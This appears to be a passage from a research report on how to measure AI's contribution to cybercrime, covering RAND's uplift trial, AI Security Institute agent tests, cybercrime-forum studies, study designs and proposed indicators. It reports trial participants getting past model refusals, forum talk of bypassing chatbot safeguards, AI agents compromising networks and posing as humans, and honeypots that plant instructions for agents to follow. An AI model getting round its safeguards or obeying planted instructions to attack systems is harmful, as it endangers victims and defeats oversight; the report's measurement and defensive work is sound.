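If income rose while the number of victims stayed the same, AI might be helping criminals choose richer targets or negotiate better. S-RM reports that established groups' messages have become more polished and better at pressuring victims, and DLA Piper's summary suggests that language models are the cause. The rise in the share of S-RM's clients who paid would be consistent with this. But the same groups also attack other companies' clients, and Akira was prominent in both S-RM's and At-Bay's cases. If better messages were persuading many more victims to pay, the share of At-Bay's clients who paid should also have risen, but it didn't.

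## Which study designs can separate AI's effect from everything else?

An insurer can see that claims have risen by a fifth, but it has no group of attackers without AI to compare with. Researchers can create that comparison with an experiment, or look for crimes, places and times where AI made less difference. Where neither is possible, they can ask experts to estimate what would have happened without AI.

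### A trial that gave half the participants AI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled and motivated, so a gap in their performance too large to be luck must come from the AI.

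The participants, who ranged from novices to technical users, tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Nearly all failed at the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on completing whole attacks were not statistically significant.

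That doesn't mean AI had no effect, because a trial of this size can easily miss a large one. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would be:

> 18 ± 1.96 × √(20 × 80 ÷ 40 + 38 × 62 ÷ 40) ≈ 18 ± 19.5 percentage points

With these invented group sizes and finishing rates, AI might have very slightly lowered novices' success rate or almost tripled it. RAND would have needed about 190 novices, more people than the whole trial included, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect. The apparent difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it compares two uncertain estimates.

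Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both comparisons also include only the people who finished, who weren't selected at random. If AI helped some weak participants to finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, the comparison understates how much time AI saved.

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. They think it gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them at every step. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI may affect beginners mainly by increasing the number who attempt attacks. A trial can't measure that increase because the researchers recruit everyone in it.

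Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI got refusals, and 40% of these participants, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. An attacker using a model without safeguards might have gained more than the participants did.

### The models improved faster than the trial could finish

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, some of the same researchers published a follow-up that superseded it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. Participants in the trial had spent up to eight hours with a chatbot and mostly failed.

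The researchers typed simple instructions that needed no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with novices. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the low times and costs may be slightly understated.

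The AI Security Institute has also tested models without human participants. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two simulated networks. Each generation did better than the one before with the same amount of computing, and giving a model ten times as much computing improved its results by up to 59%. Since the networks stayed the same, the improvement between generations must come from the models, whereas a rise in Amazon's honeypot count could have other causes.

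In November 2026 the institute tested a harder network, called Zero Energy. According to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its builders had planted no way in, and the two OpenAI models still compromised it without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives more detail:

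| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would get into other companies' networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

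RAND's trial and the institute's test address only the chance that an attempt succeeds under artificial conditions, not harm in the world. RAND's participants didn't have to decide whether crime was worth the risk of prison, find a victim who could pay, or turn stolen data into money. The institute compared models with one another, not attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. If a state's hackers would otherwise have spent $50,000 on salaries to break into the same network, a model that does it for $168 adds harm only if they use the savings to attack somebody else or do more damage.

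Failures in such tests can be more informative than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is fairly good evidence that criminals couldn't have used it to break into similar networks without skilled help. Its successors passed, so criminals might now be able to do this if they get around the safeguards, but the test doesn't show how many will.

Even a large comparison of people with and without AI can mislead if AI access isn't assigned at random. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges. But teams seem to have chosen which category to enter, and people who can set up an AI agent may also be better hackers. RAND's much smaller trial didn't have this problem.

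### What criminals tell one another

Researchers can get closer to real crime by reading what offenders write. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for product names such as Claude and GPT, and for general words such as "prompt" and "model". After dropping threads started before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, running to December 10, 2025.

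Nobody could read all of those, so two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them looked through more than 20,000 further discussions. The 3,203 included 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as being about coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues found that the language model's selection gave a "wholly misleading" picture on its own, because it made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was. The random threads showed what most members were doing.

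They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots for criminals, but hardly anyone reported getting anything useful from them. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Ordinary coding assistants saved time for people who could already program, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. Members complained that ways around the big chatbots' safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week. AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

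The beginners' preference for ready-made scripts affects how to interpret RAND's trial. Without AI, beginners can still get scripts, instructions and sometimes patient help from strangers on forums. If the control group lacks these, it will do worse than real beginners without AI, and the trial will overstate what AI adds.

Some of the forum evidence suggests negative uplift. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, which left fewer victims, and that people had become more suspicious of automated messages. Operators of spam websites lost visitors to Google's AI summaries. These effects don't depend on criminals using AI, so a count of AI-enabled attacks would miss them.

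Hughes and colleagues mainly argue that if AI were giving criminals large gains, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it. They found almost no such market for hacking. The argument works best for anything criminals can profitably sell, and less well for a method that stops working once others copy it, since whoever finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret because it can follow either success or failure. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed help. Discussion of dark AI also declined, but there they concluded that the products weren't much use. Both explanations may be right, because the researchers also read what the members wrote, but thread counts alone couldn't have distinguished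 the two cases.

The team later extended the data to July 10, 2026, which brought the sample to 175,290 threads. If both searches covered the same sites, matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. But the database may also have grown, and a whole thread matches if one member uses the word "model", so the increase alone is weak evidence of more harm. After reading the new posts, Hughes and colleagues concluded that many members had begun using Claude for ordinary programming, but they still found no evidence of major disruption to hacking. Many members announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

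The University of Edinburgh's May 2026 summary of the study, written before this extension, says cybercriminals "have been struggling to adopt AI", but that was already out of date for coding.

The study also misses state hackers and closed criminal groups, who may matter most but don't discuss their work on forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Their data end before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The study is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't transformed open, low-level cybercrime by mid-2026, but weak evidence about AI's effect on espionage or the best ransomware groups.

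### Later reports that point the other way

The evidence since then is less reassuring. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agent software originally written to test defences, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The July ransomware case, in which an AI agent carried out most of the attack, also fits this pattern.

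But the NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. It said the tools made attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. If so, uplift would come mainly from more attempts and from finding weaknesses that human attackers would have missed.

Attacks overall may not have risen as much as AI-assisted ones. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin reported much the same about the exploitation of software flaws. If criminals who would have attacked anyway switched to AI agents, AI-assisted attacks would rise sharply while the total stayed about the same.

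AI-assisted attacks may also be easier to detect. The NCSC describes the agent tools as noisy, which currently makes them easy for defenders to spot. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt a month, and defenders notice 20% of attempts by people and 60% of attempts by agents. If half of the attackers switch to agents, detected attempts double from 200 to 400 a month, even though the total stays at 1,000. If future tools are quieter, the count could fall while harm rises.

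### Why ChatGPT's release date is a poor dividing line

A simple way to look for AI's effect is to compare abuse before and after November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Hughes and colleagues mention one study that used this comparison on reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams, and found that reports of both had increased. They don't treat this as proof that AI caused the increase.

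Any series that is already growing will pass such a test. If reports rise by 2% every month, they will average 27% more in the twelve months after any date than in the twelve months before it. Researchers can allow for this by extending the old trend and checking whether the new figures rise above it, but the result then depends on how they draw the trend. A straight line and a curve that grows by a fixed percentage can fit the earlier figures almost equally well and give quite different forecasts.

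Seasonal patterns can also look like an effect of AI. One of the series of denial-of-service attacks that Hiesgen and colleagues studied declined in the second half of each year. In a series like that, the six months after November 30 will tend to have more attacks than the six months before, even without the release of ChatGPT. A good check is to repeat the comparison for November 30 in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Any increase after those dates can't be due to ChatGPT, which was released in 2022.

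Other events are harder to separate from AI's effect. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, which may have changed how scammers approached investors and how many people reported losses. Police closed sites that sold denial-of-service attacks in December, and a few months later scammers lost Freenom, which had given them free web addresses. A study that finds a break in the trend at the end of 2022 can't show whether AI or one of these events caused it.

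The date is also a poor guide to when criminals began to benefit. They had to learn to use the models, and the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's. If uplift grew slowly over three years, there would be no sudden break. The presence or absence of a break in late 2022 is therefore weak evidence about whether AI had an effect.

### Comparing crimes that AI helps with crimes that it doesn't

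A *difference-in-differences* study adds a comparison group. Researchers measure how much something changed where they expect a large effect, and subtract how much it changed where they expect little or none. In this invented example, AI should be very useful for frauds that need long written conversations, and of little use for copying bank cards at cash machines:

| Type of fraud | Before | After | Change |
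|---|---|---|---|
| Long written conversations | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Copied bank cards | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Difference | | | 20 |

A before-and-after study would have attributed all 50 extra conversation frauds to AI. The comparison suggests that 30 of them would have happened anyway, perhaps because the economy was weak or victims reported more, so AI's estimated effect is 20 frauds.

This estimate is right only if the two types of fraud would have grown equally without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two grew equally in the previous period. Suppose conversation fraud rose from 80 to 100 in that period, and card fraud from 95 to 100. Conversation fraud already grew by 15 more than card fraud, and if that difference had continued, AI's effect would be 5, not 20.

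The estimate can also be too low if AI helped the card thieves, for example by choosing which machines to target. If AI caused 10 of their 30 extra frauds, then only 20 of the 50 extra conversation frauds would have happened without it. AI would then have caused 30 extra conversation frauds, and 40 extra frauds across both types.

Criminals can also move from one type of fraud to the other. Suppose both types would have reached 140 without AI, but AI led some card thieves to switch to conversation fraud, moving 10 frauds from one column to the other. We'd see the 150 and 130 in the table and estimate an effect of 20, though AI hadn't added any frauds. Researchers need to look at the total as well as the difference to detect this shift.

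When the two groups start at different levels, the estimate also depends on whether we compare absolute or percentage changes. If conversation fraud had risen from 200 to 300 while card fraud rose from 100 to 130, assuming that both would have grown by the same amount without AI gives an effect of 70. Assuming that both would have grown by the same percentage puts conversation fraud at 260 without AI, so the effect is 40. Researchers should choose between these assumptions before they see the results, ideally by checking which fitted earlier years better.

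With only one crime in each group, a single event can ruin the study. If banks introduced safer cards that year, card fraud would grow less and AI's apparent effect would rise. Comparing many groups, such as speakers of different languages, would help. Hughes and colleagues note that shared language still shapes cybercrime markets and that better translation could open up new ones. If AI has opened up new markets in this way, fraud against speakers of Finnish or Hungarian should have grown faster than fraud against English speakers, whom foreign criminals could already write to. A new banking rule in Finland could distort the result for Finnish, but probably not the overall result across twenty languages.

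### Looking for days when attackers lost access

Police operations against sites that sell denial-of-service attacks are a useful model for studying AI because they shut down many sites on known dates. If the closed sites mostly sold one type of attack, researchers can use other types as the comparison group. However, Hiesgen and colleagues found that attacks dipped only slightly after one operation and less consistently after the next.

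A long outage at a major AI company might be the closest equivalent. Counts of scans and blocked emails are poor measures of yearly harm, but companies record them to the second, so they are well suited to studying an outage of a few hours. Suppose an email filter normally blocks 1,000 fraudulent messages an hour, and that count falls to 700 during an outage. Chance alone would usually change the count by about 30. Real traffic varies more than that, so researchers would have to compare the same hours on other days and look for the same dip in several outages.

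If researchers found a drop in attacks during an AI company's outage, they'd know that criminals were relying on that company's models at the time, but not how much uplift the models gave them. Criminals who lost AI for an afternoon might wait, while criminals who lost it for a year would go back to templates and hired writers, so a 30% drop in one afternoon could go with a 5% drop over a year. The outage could also understate the uplift, because attacks wouldn't drop if the attackers had prepared their messages the day before or could switch to another model.

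Blocks on AI services in particular countries last longer, but they are hard to learn from because criminals and their victims are often in different countries. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, but many of the criminals who defraud Italians live elsewhere and could still use it, so comparing Italian victims with French ones would reveal very little. Researchers would have to compare criminals working from Italy with criminals working from France, which is difficult because criminals are especially likely to hide where they are.

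Companies release new models often, so researchers could test many release dates instead of one. If a certain type of attack rose after most major releases but not after randomly chosen dates, that would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a single break in the trend in 2022. But several companies now release strong models within weeks of one another, so the period after one release overlaps with the period before the next. Attackers may also take months to start using a new model.

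### Building an estimate from its parts

When no good comparison exists, researchers can ask experts to estimate one. Murray and colleagues, whose team was led by the non-profit SaferAI, split the expected yearly harm from each of their nine types of attack into four factors:

> Harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team estimated each factor first for a world with little or no AI, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. For one scenario, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used language models to simulate the experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

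Volume uplift, the change in the number of attacks, covers the first two factors:

> Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (the same product without AI)

As the earlier example of better targeting showed, volume uplift can be below 1 when AI adds harm. This can happen even if more groups attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 espionage groups would each make 10 attempts a year without AI. With AI there are 24 groups, but each makes only 7 attempts because it chooses its targets better and stops once it has what it wants. Attempts fall from 200 to 168, a volume uplift of 0.84. If the chance of success rises from 5% to 8% and the damage per success rises from $2 million to $2.5 million, expected harm rises by 68%, from $20 million to $33.6 million.

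Murray and colleagues found no single factor that explained most of the uplift. In their model, AI increased the quantity of attacks in some scenarios and their quality in others. These results are estimates, not observations, and the model isolates AI's effect only through an assumption about what the world would look like without AI.

Small errors in the factors also compound. If experts overestimate AI's effect on each of the four by 20%, their estimate of the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it will be about double the true value. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. The simulated experts usually predicted less uplift than the human ones, so the result also depends on who makes the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the main benefit as helping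 experts find exactly where they disagree.

The other designs can settle some of those disagreements. A trial like RAND's can replace a guess about how much AI improves a beginner's chance of success with a measurement, and a comparison between types of crime can show whether the predicted rise in harm has happened. It is harder to estimate how many people attempt an attack because of AI, since trials recruit their attackers and forums include only people who post.

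Murray and colleagues' model will also need a new way to account for AI progress. Their estimates are based on how well an AI model scores on two hacking benchmarks. Once AI models can solve every task in them, the scores stop rising, and the method gives the same estimate of danger for all stronger models. Sperisen and colleagues think exercises like RAND's are already close to that point, and recommend tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, but they would give better estimates of an attack's chance of success than tests on an unguarded network.

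## Which indicators would be worth collecting?

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how much AI changes each part of an attack, because nobody collects that information. Some of it would be fairly cheap to collect, but a new indicator can easily repeat the faults of the old ones. Five tests cover most of those faults:

1. The definition is stable, so the same attack would count the same way in two different years.
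2. The denominator is known, so a count can become a rate.
3. A rise in the indicator means more harm, or more of something that usually leads to harm.
4. The records contain evidence of what AI did, and not only that somebody used it.
5. Some comparison can stand in for the counterfactual, such as similar crimes where AI is of little help.

Insurers' claim frequency and well-run victimisation surveys mostly pass the first three tests and fail the other two.

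GovAI suggests looking for AI-generated code in malware, following what criminals write about AI on forums, and watching for changes in the labour market for fraud. Murray and colleagues estimate *target uplift*, the extent to which AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger ones. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend honeypots that detect AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024) had already built one, which they describe in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* favours combining AI providers' logs with investigations of the same attacks. Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, propose five measures for incident responders, including the share of an attacker's actions that AI carried out.

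Security vendors often quote the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by two vendors, Miggo and AWS, that AI has cut this time to hours. Nobody seems to publish the share of attacks by unskilled people, but it would help show whether AI has lowered the skill that cybercrime requires, which Hughes and colleagues investigated.

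| Indicator | Proposed by | Stable definition | Denominator | Link to harm | AI's part | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful attacks by unskilled people | Follows from Hughes and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Vendors, as in Stevens | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Prices and staffing in criminal services | GovAI (staffing) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
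| AI-written code in malware | GovAI | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Forum discussion of AI | GovAI | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Honeypots that recognise AI agents | Reworr and Volkov, Mittelsteadt and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Provider logs matched to victims | *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
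| AI's share of attackers' actions | Abid and Nanda | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shift towards larger victims | Murray and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Other people would grade some rows differently. The "no" for Abid and Nanda's definition comes from a contradiction in their paper. They define the measure as AI's actions divided by all actions, which can't exceed 1, but they rate anything up to 1.0 as "minimal or no influence". Even an attack that AI carried out entirely would get that rating.

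### Attacks by people without prior skill

One indicator worth collecting is the share of successful attacks carried out by beginners, which should grow if AI lets them do what only experts could do before. Existing data don't include that share. Guru and colleagues graded the skill of the people behind 832 banned accounts and found that it correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. They also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude for work inside victims' networks. But Anthropic had caught these people, and many may never have succeeded in an attack.

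A national agency could have investigators grade the attackers' skill in 200 successful attacks a year, chosen at random. If beginners' share rose from 10% to 20%, the increase would be about 2.8 standard errors, so it probably wouldn't be due to chance. The increase would suggest uplift if the number of attacks by beginners had also risen, especially in kinds of attack for which criminals can't rent a ready-made kit.

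Beginners' share of attacks can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose police arrest enough experts to prevent 80 of their 180 attacks. Beginners' share then rises from 10% to 17%, although they still carry out 20 attacks.

Worse, investigators usually judge skill from the quality of the work. A beginner with a good AI agent may leave the same traces as an expert, so the indicator could fall just as AI began to help beginners most. Investigators would need evidence about the person instead, such as court records after an arrest, or questions to a chatbot that no expert would need to ask. Both kinds of evidence exist for only a small and unusual group of attackers.

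### Time to exploitation, and whose AI shortened it

Publicly reported software flaws get a standard label, a CVE number. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on November 18 that disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026), CISA added 324 flaws to it between January 1 and November 27, 45% more than the 224 it added in the same period of 2025.

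Four fifths of the growth came after July. Additions through July rose from 152 to 172, while additions from August onward rose from 72 to 152. This fits the British NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks since September. But each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it on one victim or ten thousand, and CISA decides when the evidence is good enough to list it. Only 28 entries were marked as used in ransomware, compared with 29 the year before, though the newest entries have had less time to get that mark.

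Defenders' AI could have produced much of this growth. Suppose researchers disclose 50,000 flaws in one year and attackers use 0.4% of them, or 200. The next year, those figures stay the same, but defenders' AI finds another 50,000 flaws, mostly in obscure products, and attackers use 0.1% of those, or 50. The catalogue's yearly count rises by 25%, from 200 to 250, even if no attacker has used AI, while the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use falls from 0.4% to 0.25%. In the real data, that share has fallen if disclosures grew by more than 45% this year.

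Defenders' AI can also make attackers look faster. If a defender's AI finds a flaw that attackers have secretly used for a year, the records will show the flaw as already exploited on the day it was disclosed. This shortens the typical time from disclosure to exploitation, even though the attack is old.

KBY Technologies notes that 71% of this year's additions have a 2026 CVE number and infers that defenders have less time to patch. That may well be true, but a sharp rise in new flaws would also raise that percentage, even if attackers took as long as ever to exploit each one. In addition, a count made in early December can't record a time to exploitation of more than about two months for a flaw disclosed in October, so attackers always seem to have exploited the latest flaws quickly.

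It would be better to follow each flaw disclosed in a given month for 90 days and publish the share that attackers began to use within 7, 30 and 90 days. Flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure and flaws that defenders found with AI would go in separate columns. If attackers' AI matters, the 7-day share should rise among flaws that people found, for products of similar importance. The rise should be largest for the kinds of flaws that AI agents handle well in tests, which would allow a difference-in-differences comparison.

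Even that result could have another cause. Security researchers publish working demonstrations of flaws, and if AI lets them do so sooner, attackers without AI will also start exploiting those flaws sooner. The record for each flaw should therefore include the date of the first public demonstration.

Amazon's newest honeypot figures don't measure how fast attackers work. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the median time between a new sensor going online and an attack aimed at AI systems fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. That time isn't counted from the disclosure of a flaw, and the attackers may or may not use AI. If attacks arrive at random, eleven times as many would shorten the wait this much without anybody working faster. Attempts against AI systems did rise about ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026,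 compared with 80% growth for other technology, probably in part because more companies now run AI systems worth attacking.

### Prices and staffing in criminal services

Criminals buy translations, fake websites, stolen passwords and other people's labour. If AI makes some of these cheaper to supply, their prices should fall. No one seems to publish a regular index of these prices, though the Cambridge database that Hughes and colleagues used probably contains enough advertisements to start one. Hughes and colleagues found no serious disruption to established criminal business models, which is weak evidence that prices had not collapsed by then.

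A fall in price could mean either that AI has made the service cheaper to provide or that criminals want it less. The number of sales helps distinguish the two. Suppose the price of a set of scam messages in Finnish drops from $200 to $50. If sellers also handle three times as many orders, the messages have probably become cheaper to produce. If orders have dropped too, Finnish banks may have become better at stopping the fraud, or scammers may now write the messages themselves with a chatbot.

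Prices of things criminals need but AI can't provide might be more informative. For example, scammers need bank accounts in other people's names to receive stolen money. If AI lets scammers defraud many more people, they will compete for these accounts and the price should rise. A police operation against the people who lend their accounts would also raise the price, so analysts would have to compare prices across many countries.

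An indicator based on scam companies' job advertisements would need a measure of losses beside it, because staffing is easy to misread. If a company replaces half of its 100 writers with AI and steals as much as before, the indicator would fall and the company's profits would rise, but AI would have added no harm. If it keeps all 100 and they now defraud twice as many people, the indicator would stay flat, but AI could have added a lot of harm.

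### AI-written code in malware samples

Security companies already collect huge numbers of malicious programs, so GovAI's suggestion would take little extra work. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software. The researchers chose accounts with detailed records, and many of the programs may never have reached a victim, so this figure doesn't measure the share of malware that AI wrote.

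A rising share of AI-written samples could just mean that criminals write code the way other programmers now do, so analysts would also need to measure the share among legitimate programs, as with emails. Samples are also a poor unit to count, because a criminal with AI can produce a thousand versions of one program as easily as ten. Counting infected machines would be more useful, as would checking whether AI-written malware infects more machines, or goes unnoticed for longer, than other malware released in the same month. However, better-organised gangs may adopt AI sooner, and their programs would probably have done better even without it.

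Of the six indicators discussed in detail here, this one seems the least worth collecting. It provides little information about harm, and its detector will probably become less useful over time.

### Honeypots that recognise AI agents

Reworr and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, put decoys on ten internet addresses and planted instructions in the text that visitors see. An AI agent might follow the instructions, while ordinary attack software would ignore them. A person might also follow them, but more slowly, so the researchers measured response times too. They counted a visitor as a possible agent if it followed the instructions, and as a confirmed one if it also responded quickly.

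| Reading | Attempts recorded | Possible agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8.1 million | 8 | – |
| December 2025 | 16.6 million | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

(The December figures come from the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the 2026 ones from Mittelsteadt and colleagues.)

The decoys had detected only 14 possible agents by December 2025, so even rare errors matter a lot. One false alarm per million attempts would have produced about 17. In one early case, the visitor often took over ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected a human. According to the dashboard, the 14 detections also came from only seven internet addresses, so a few attackers may account for most of them.

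At the earlier rate, the next 4.4 million attempts should have included about four more possible agents, but there were none. Agents may have remained rare among attackers of such simple decoys. Or the method may have been becoming less effective, because developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, and an agent that ignored them would have looked like any other software.

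*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't depend on such instructions. Its decoys require visitors to do something revealing, such as writing a short note, before they get what they came for. In tests, the method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It also identified the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, in 92% of runs with four candidates. When the researchers told agents to hide their identity, the agents' writing still gave useful clues.

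The share of detected agents running on downloadable models could help determine whether attackers are leaving the hosted models that providers can monitor. If that share rose from 20% to 60% while the total kept growing, provider logs would be losing their value. But the classifier compares writing only with that of models it knows, so it could mistake a new model for an old one.

Detectors also misidentify who is behind the traffic. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 414,210 visits to one marketplace by password-testing bots disguised as AI agents, and a real agent that posed as an ordinary browser. Even a genuine agent may not belong to a criminal. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempts by AI agents to hack public data providers, and links at least some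 of the agents' activity to swarms that others had traced to OpenAI.

A decoy has no real customers or money, so counting the AI agents that visit one measures prevalence at best. To get closer to measuring harm, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest building decoys with defences of varying difficulty. Operators could then publish how many visitors of any kind get through the hardest defences, per thousand decoys. If that number rose and agents made up most of the increase, attackers with AI would be succeeding where few had before. If agents appeared among those visitors while the total stayed flat, they would probably just be replacing human attackers.

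Amazon's honeypots now record nearly 2 billion contacts a day, according to Sugue, up from the 750 million that Capacity reported in May. AWS judged with "moderate confidence" that one visitor was an autonomous agent, after it took 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a typing error. A monthly count of such visitors would be far more useful than total contacts.

### Provider logs matched to victim outcomes

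AI providers know what their users tried to do, but victims, insurers and the police hold the information about the resulting damage. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that Google already compares Gemini's records with evidence from real incidents. In the case of the activist who used stolen keys to Claude, Anthropic knew of 42 targets and at least 14 break-ins. If a trusted third party could look up those 42 organisations in insurers' and regulators' files, we'd have a rough figure for the damage.

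A high total would show that attackers caused a lot of harm while using the model, though they might have done the same without it. Providers could estimate uplift better by using the timing of their bans. Suppose staff can't review every flagged account at once, so they review accounts of similar apparent risk in random order. Some attackers lose access on the first day and others after three weeks. Investigators track both groups' attacks, including those after the ban. If attackers banned early have 1.0 victims each on average and attackers banned late have 1.5, the three weeks of access added about half a victim per attacker. With 100 attackers in each group, the gap would be about three standard errors, but fewer if a handful of attackers had most of the victims.

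The order of the bans has to be random. If staff banned the most dangerous people first, those people might still go on to hurt more victims than those not yet banned, and access to the model would seem to reduce harm. The method would also measure only the harm added by one provider's model, not by AI as a whole, since banned attackers could switch to a competitor's model.

Investigators would lose track of some attackers after a ban, which is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Still, no other indicator in the table combines evidence of what AI did with a measure of real losses.

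### A question for the incident form

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI models were used or how existing defences performed. Four short questions on a reporting form would be more useful than a single yes-or-no box for AI, which would repeat the problems of the FBI's and NCMEC's labels.

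Suppose a criminal group persuades an accountant at the furniture importer to send $180,000 to the wrong account. The bank recovers $60,000, and the investigation and repairs cost $45,000. The group had run the same fraud in English for three years and had twice hired a translator to try it in other languages. Police later seize a laptop with the group's chatbot history.

| Question | Possible answers | The importer's case |
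|---|---|---|
| At which stages did the attackers use AI? | Choosing the victim; deceiving staff; breaking in; working inside the network; extortion; none found; nobody looked | Deceiving staff; none found at other stages |
| How strong is the evidence? | Attackers' or provider's records; technical traces; style or speed; victim's belief | Attackers' records |
| Could they have done it without AI? | About as well; more slowly or less often; probably not; can't tell | Less often, because they would have needed a translator |
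| What was the loss? | Money not recovered; recovery costs; lost business | $120,000; $45,000; none |

Two investigators should answer the third question separately, each with a probability. If one puts the chance that the group would have defrauded the importer without AI at 40% and the other at 70%, AI's expected contribution to the $165,000 loss is between about $50,000 and $100,000. It would be lower if the group would otherwise have spent the time defrauding somebody else. These are still judgements, but readers could see how much the investigators disagree.

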